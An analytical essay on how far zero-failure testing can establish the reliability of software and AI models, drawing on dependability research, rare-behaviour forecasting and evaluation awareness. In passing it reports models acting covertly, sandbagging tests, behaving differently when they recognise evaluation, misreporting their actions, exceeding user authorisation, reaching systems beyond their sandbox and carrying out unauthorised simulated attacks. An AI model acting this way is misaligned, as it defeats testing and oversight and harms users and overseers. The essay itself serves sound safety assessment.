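Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent trials drawn from the same mix of requests it will later receive. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Any higher rate would make a run without failures even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1 in 1,000 the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

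At a rate of 1 in 1,000, ten million uses would produce 10,000 failures, a number the trials neither establish nor rule out. The method alone does not give a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound, because that requires a prior. With Laplace's prior, the probability is about 95 per cent, and we should expect about 3,300 failures in the ten million uses.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what such records can establish about software in aircraft, power stations and other dangerous settings. They considered an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their way of representing ignorance, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

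t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and one chance in ten of lasting another 9,000. Rules for civil aircraft commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This observer would have to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds of another billion. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

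An observer who is already confident that a program is reliable needs less testing, but the testing then adds little to that confidence. In one simple model, someone who wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours, must believe before testing that it has an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours. The same problem affects self-driving cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, and a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher.

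Finding and repairing faults helps less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that engineers repaired as it failed. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and those that remain cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

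All these calculations assume independent trials. If 3,000 test questions are 30 questions with the wording changed, and the model treats all the versions alike, we have only 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that her tests are correlated. If she thinks the software may be perfect, further successes never lower her confidence, but they cannot raise it above a fixed ceiling. If she rules out perfection, a long run of successes can eventually *reduce* her confidence that the failure rate is low, because we would also expect an unbroken run if the tests were all nearly the same.

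Cheaper computing has removed part of the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that engineers can now simulate very long periods of testing, so doubts about whether the tests are realistic and correctly scored matter more. Both doubts apply to AI models. A developer can run a million trials overnight, but will probably need another program to identify the failures.

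### Extending trust gradually

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much longer people can operate a system before the probability of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. They call this period the confidence horizon. This is a more modest goal than showing that the system is safe for its whole life.

Their method requires one judgement in advance, the probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. It then makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. If the system is faulty, let x be the probability that it would have survived its past operation without an accident. The probability that it will now survive k times as long again is at least the smallest value, over all possible x, of

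[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x].

If P is 0.9 and k is 5, the smallest value is about 0.94, when x is about 0.69. A severe fault would already have appeared, so the most worrying fault is one mild enough to have probably escaped notice so far but serious enough to cause an accident later.

The table gives the values of P that Bishop and colleagues calculated for 95 per cent confidence.

| Further operation without an accident | Required prior probability of no dangerous fault |
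|---|---|
| One fifth of past operation | 0.50 |
| As long as past operation | 0.82 |
| 5 times past operation | 0.92 |
| 100 times past operation | 0.95 |

A record with no failures can considerably strengthen a prediction about a short further period. For a period 100 times as long as the record, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior. Ten million uses is about 3,300 times as many as 3,000 trials, so a prediction from those trials would depend even more on the prior.

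Growth in use also shortens the horizon. With a fixed number of vehicles and a k of 5, one year without an accident covers the next five years. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, that year covers only about the next year and five months, because more vehicles are on the road. The use of an AI product can grow faster. If its use has been doubling every three months and continues to do so, its record covers less than the next eight months at the same k, however long the product has been in use.

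The method suits a simple machine in a controlled place, such as a self-driving truck in a mine. The method's creators do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a car for ordinary roads has no dangerous faults, and the same is surely true of a large language model. They suggest assuming instead that the failure rate is probably below some very low bound. But then no amount of safe operation can improve the prediction beyond that bound, unless engineers find other evidence to improve the bound itself.

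### Forecasting failures that the tests did not contain

Counting passes and failures leaves out how close each pass came to failing. Suppose a model refuses two requests for dangerous instructions. If we repeated them many times, one might get the instructions once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that have not yet occurred.

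A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a model's response to it will show a particular unwanted behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful sentence without waiting for it to do so. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of queries to estimate the highest one in a larger sample.

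Here is an invented example. Suppose that the top 1 per cent of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1 per cent have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query, roughly | Basis |
|---|---|---|
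| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

The researchers fitted this relationship to the ten most dangerous queries in each sample. In their main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

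The method also tended to err on the safer side, underestimating the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for key words. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most effective query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

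The researchers also tested models on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying themselves elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions that tell a model what job it is doing, then forecast the probabilities of a bad choice that would occur across thousands of other instructions. The average error was 0.05 overall and 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than the good one. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice on a questionnaire may differ from what it does in actual use.

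These results are good evidence that developers can sometimes predict failures they have never seen. But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and popular models receive billions. Jones and colleagues also assumed that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens if that is false.

### The same system in a new use

The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, so one number grew too large for the software to handle. Bishop and colleagues put the probability that this control system would destroy the rocket at 100 per cent. More successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the fault.

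Littlewood and Strigini treat reliability as a property of a product in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is for software. An engineer can expect a bridge that carries 40 tonnes to carry 30, but a model that answers difficult legal questions correctly may still fail on an easier medical one.

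Tests can predict a system's later behaviour if they represent its later use, and the same paper cites industrial experience in which such predictions proved correct in operation. With AI models, a test may fail to represent ordinary use even if it contains identical tasks, because the model may recognise that it is a test.

Evaluation awareness causes a failure of sampling. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the trials it recognises sample its behaviour under test, not its behaviour in use. Running more of these trials does not help, just as collecting more past observations does not add future cases to a sample.

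A system can behave differently when tested without having any plan of its own. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. More laboratory tests would have given the same reassuring result. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests as tests and never misbehaves when it does. If it completes 3,000 trials without a failure, only about 300 of them show how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real. The upper bound on its failure rate in those situations is then about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the trials set no bound on that rate, and the testers may not know how many tests it recognises.

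In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported experiments on this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments.

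These environments gave the model opportunities to act covertly, so neither figure estimates how often o3 did so for ordinary users. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that covert actions were less frequent with this awareness and more frequent without it, and they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. The training may still have caused most of the fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but that fall does not measure how much conduct improved in real use.

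Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. A model may delete a company's files because it believes that the company is fictional and nobody will be harmed. The tester then learns how the model behaves in cases it believes are fictional, which are again a different population from the real cases that the forecast is about.

Developers can make tests more representative by building them from past conversations with users or by releasing a model to a small group first, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This removes many of the clues that a scenario is artificial. It works less well for agents, since a tester who copies a real task must usually imitate the computers, accounts and people involved. Users may also change what they ask once a more capable model is available, and people who want to misuse it will adapt to its defences. Developers can find out how much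 these problems matter by recording their predicted failure rates before release and comparing them with the rates in use.

### A new system

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, but it shelved the new model in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

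Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name the evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model had improved in another respect, since it was less inclined to become "lazy" on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that it would lead the model to do something unsafe or unauthorised.

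These accounts all depend largely on the *Wall Street Journal*, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also give no failure rates, and outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was. Even so, the case is good evidence that a developer cannot assume a successor will behave at least as well as its predecessor. The two models came from the same company and had almost the same name. Someone who relied on those similarities would have resembled Hume's diner, who infers a loaf's secret powers from its colour. OpenAI discovered the difference by testing GPT-6.1 Astra directly.

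We cannot tell how well the tests predicted how the model would behave in use, because OpenAI did not release the model. A developer that acts on a warning usually cannot find out whether the warning was correct.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with earlier OpenAI models. Mint reports that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation.

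A model completes such an attack only if it attempts it and has the skill to succeed. If GPT-5.6 Sol made as many attempts as Astra but usually failed, the two models may have had the same tendency to attack. Testers could tell whether the models differed in tendency or skill by counting attempts as well as completed attacks. Either way, the older model's lower rate of completed attacks would have been a poor forecast of the newer one's.

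### What could connect a new system to its predecessors

A developer may argue that it trained the new model in the same way as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini analysed this argument for conventional software. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all five products of a development method have met the standard, the next still has a one-in-seven chance of failing to meet it.

This use of the rule assumes that the new product is similar enough to the old ones. They pointed out that nobody had a measure of how similar two software products are, and asked, for example, whether a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar enough to one that carries out the pilot's commands throughout the flight. Shared training data and methods give some reason to expect two AI models to behave similarly. This reason is weaker if the developer has also greatly increased the part of the training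 that rewards finished tasks, since that may encourage a model to finish them by unauthorised means.

Small improvements are often safer than a completely new design, but reinforcing one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that cannot bear it. In some large programs, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. GPT-6.1 Astra may have a similar problem, if the training that made it more persistent also made it less likely to stop and ask. The reports are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it.

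If we have good reason to think a change to a system was harmless, we can use its record from before the change as evidence about the new version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on self-driving cars by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who derive confidence in the changed software from earlier safe operation, assuming the change was an improvement. Engineers can calculate how much confidence the old record justifies on that assumption, but they still need other evidence for the assumption itself.

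Knowledge of the mechanism could supply that evidence. If researchers knew which part of a model makes it ask for permission, they could check whether further training had left that part intact. Engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional program has a certain property, but the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Developers of large AI models have no comparable account of why their models behave as they do.

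A barrier around a system is often easier to understand than the system itself. A self-driving truck may have a separate device that brakes whenever a sensor detects an obstacle too close ahead. Engineers may be able to test this device thoroughly and keep it when they replace the driving software. Similarly, a developer can limit an AI agent's access to accounts and networks. But in 2026, agents under test reached external systems that their developers had not meant them to reach, so the barriers also need testing against each new model.

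A developer can also release the new system gradually, and so rely on evidence about the system itself instead of a prediction based on its predecessors. The confidence horizon then limits how fast its use should grow. But AI developers update their products often. Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the system nor its use changes, and they doubt that this holds for cars for ordinary roads while companies are improving them so quickly. After each update that might affect the system's behaviour, the developer has to judge again how much of the old record still applies.

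Doubt about these arguments matters more than precision within them. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suppose that engineers claim a failure rate of at most q, and that the claim has a probability p of being true. If it is false, the rate is at most some much higher value Q. The probability of failure on the next use is then at most

pq + (1 − p)Q.

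Suppose that engineers are 99 per cent confident in a rate of one in a billion, and that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong. The expected rate is then at most about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of that figure comes from the 1 per cent chance of a mistake, so changing the claim to one in a trillion would make practically no difference.

A developer that infers a new model's behaviour from its predecessors should therefore ask how likely the inference is to be wrong and how badly the model could behave if it is. Safe operation lowers the estimated risk slowly. In one example, assessors who begin with 80 per cent confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 need about 1,000 uses without an accident before they can put the probability of failure on the next use at 1 in 10,000.

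### How much evidence is enough

The more harm a failure would do, the less probable it must be before we should rely on the system, although the harm does not change the probability itself. For a model that recommends restaurants, 3,000 trials without a bad recommendation are ample, but a model that sets drug doses could pass as many trials and still make thousands of dangerous errors.

For ten million uses, we can work backwards from the number of failures we could accept:

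| Acceptable failures in ten million uses | Required failure rate | Independent trials without a failure, for a 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

To show that we should expect no more than one failure, we would need three times as many trials as uses. The demands on aircraft software are extreme for the same reason. At one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini thought this requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, even though nobody could show by testing that software met it.

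Readers often took Littlewood and Strigini's paper to propose a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. In 2011, the two denied having proposed one. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. The limit for a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system differs greatly from the limit for software that controls air traffic over a whole country.

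How reliable a new AI system needs to be also depends on what it replaces. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately reliable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients. An AI model that replaces an already very safe process has to meet a much higher standard. Gradual release is a sensible way to gather evidence of reliability if early failures would be small and reversible, but a poor one if a single failure could kill many people, because the test itself exposes them to that danger.

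It is often better to design a system so that less depends on the model. Under British guidance for nuclear power, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and plants also used separate protective systems. A hospital could have a pharmacist check every dose that a model recommends. If she misses one error in 100, the hospital can accept a model that errs once in 100,000 doses and still expect only one harmful dose in ten million. It would need about 300,000 trials to test the model instead of 30 million.

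This calculation assumes that the pharmacist catches the model's errors as reliably as she catches others. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than chance would explain, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them. If the model errs mostly on unusual patients, and the pharmacist misses one in ten of those errors, the hospital should expect ten harmful doses instead of one. The hospital can estimate how often she misses the model's errors by adding some known ones to the prescriptions she checks.
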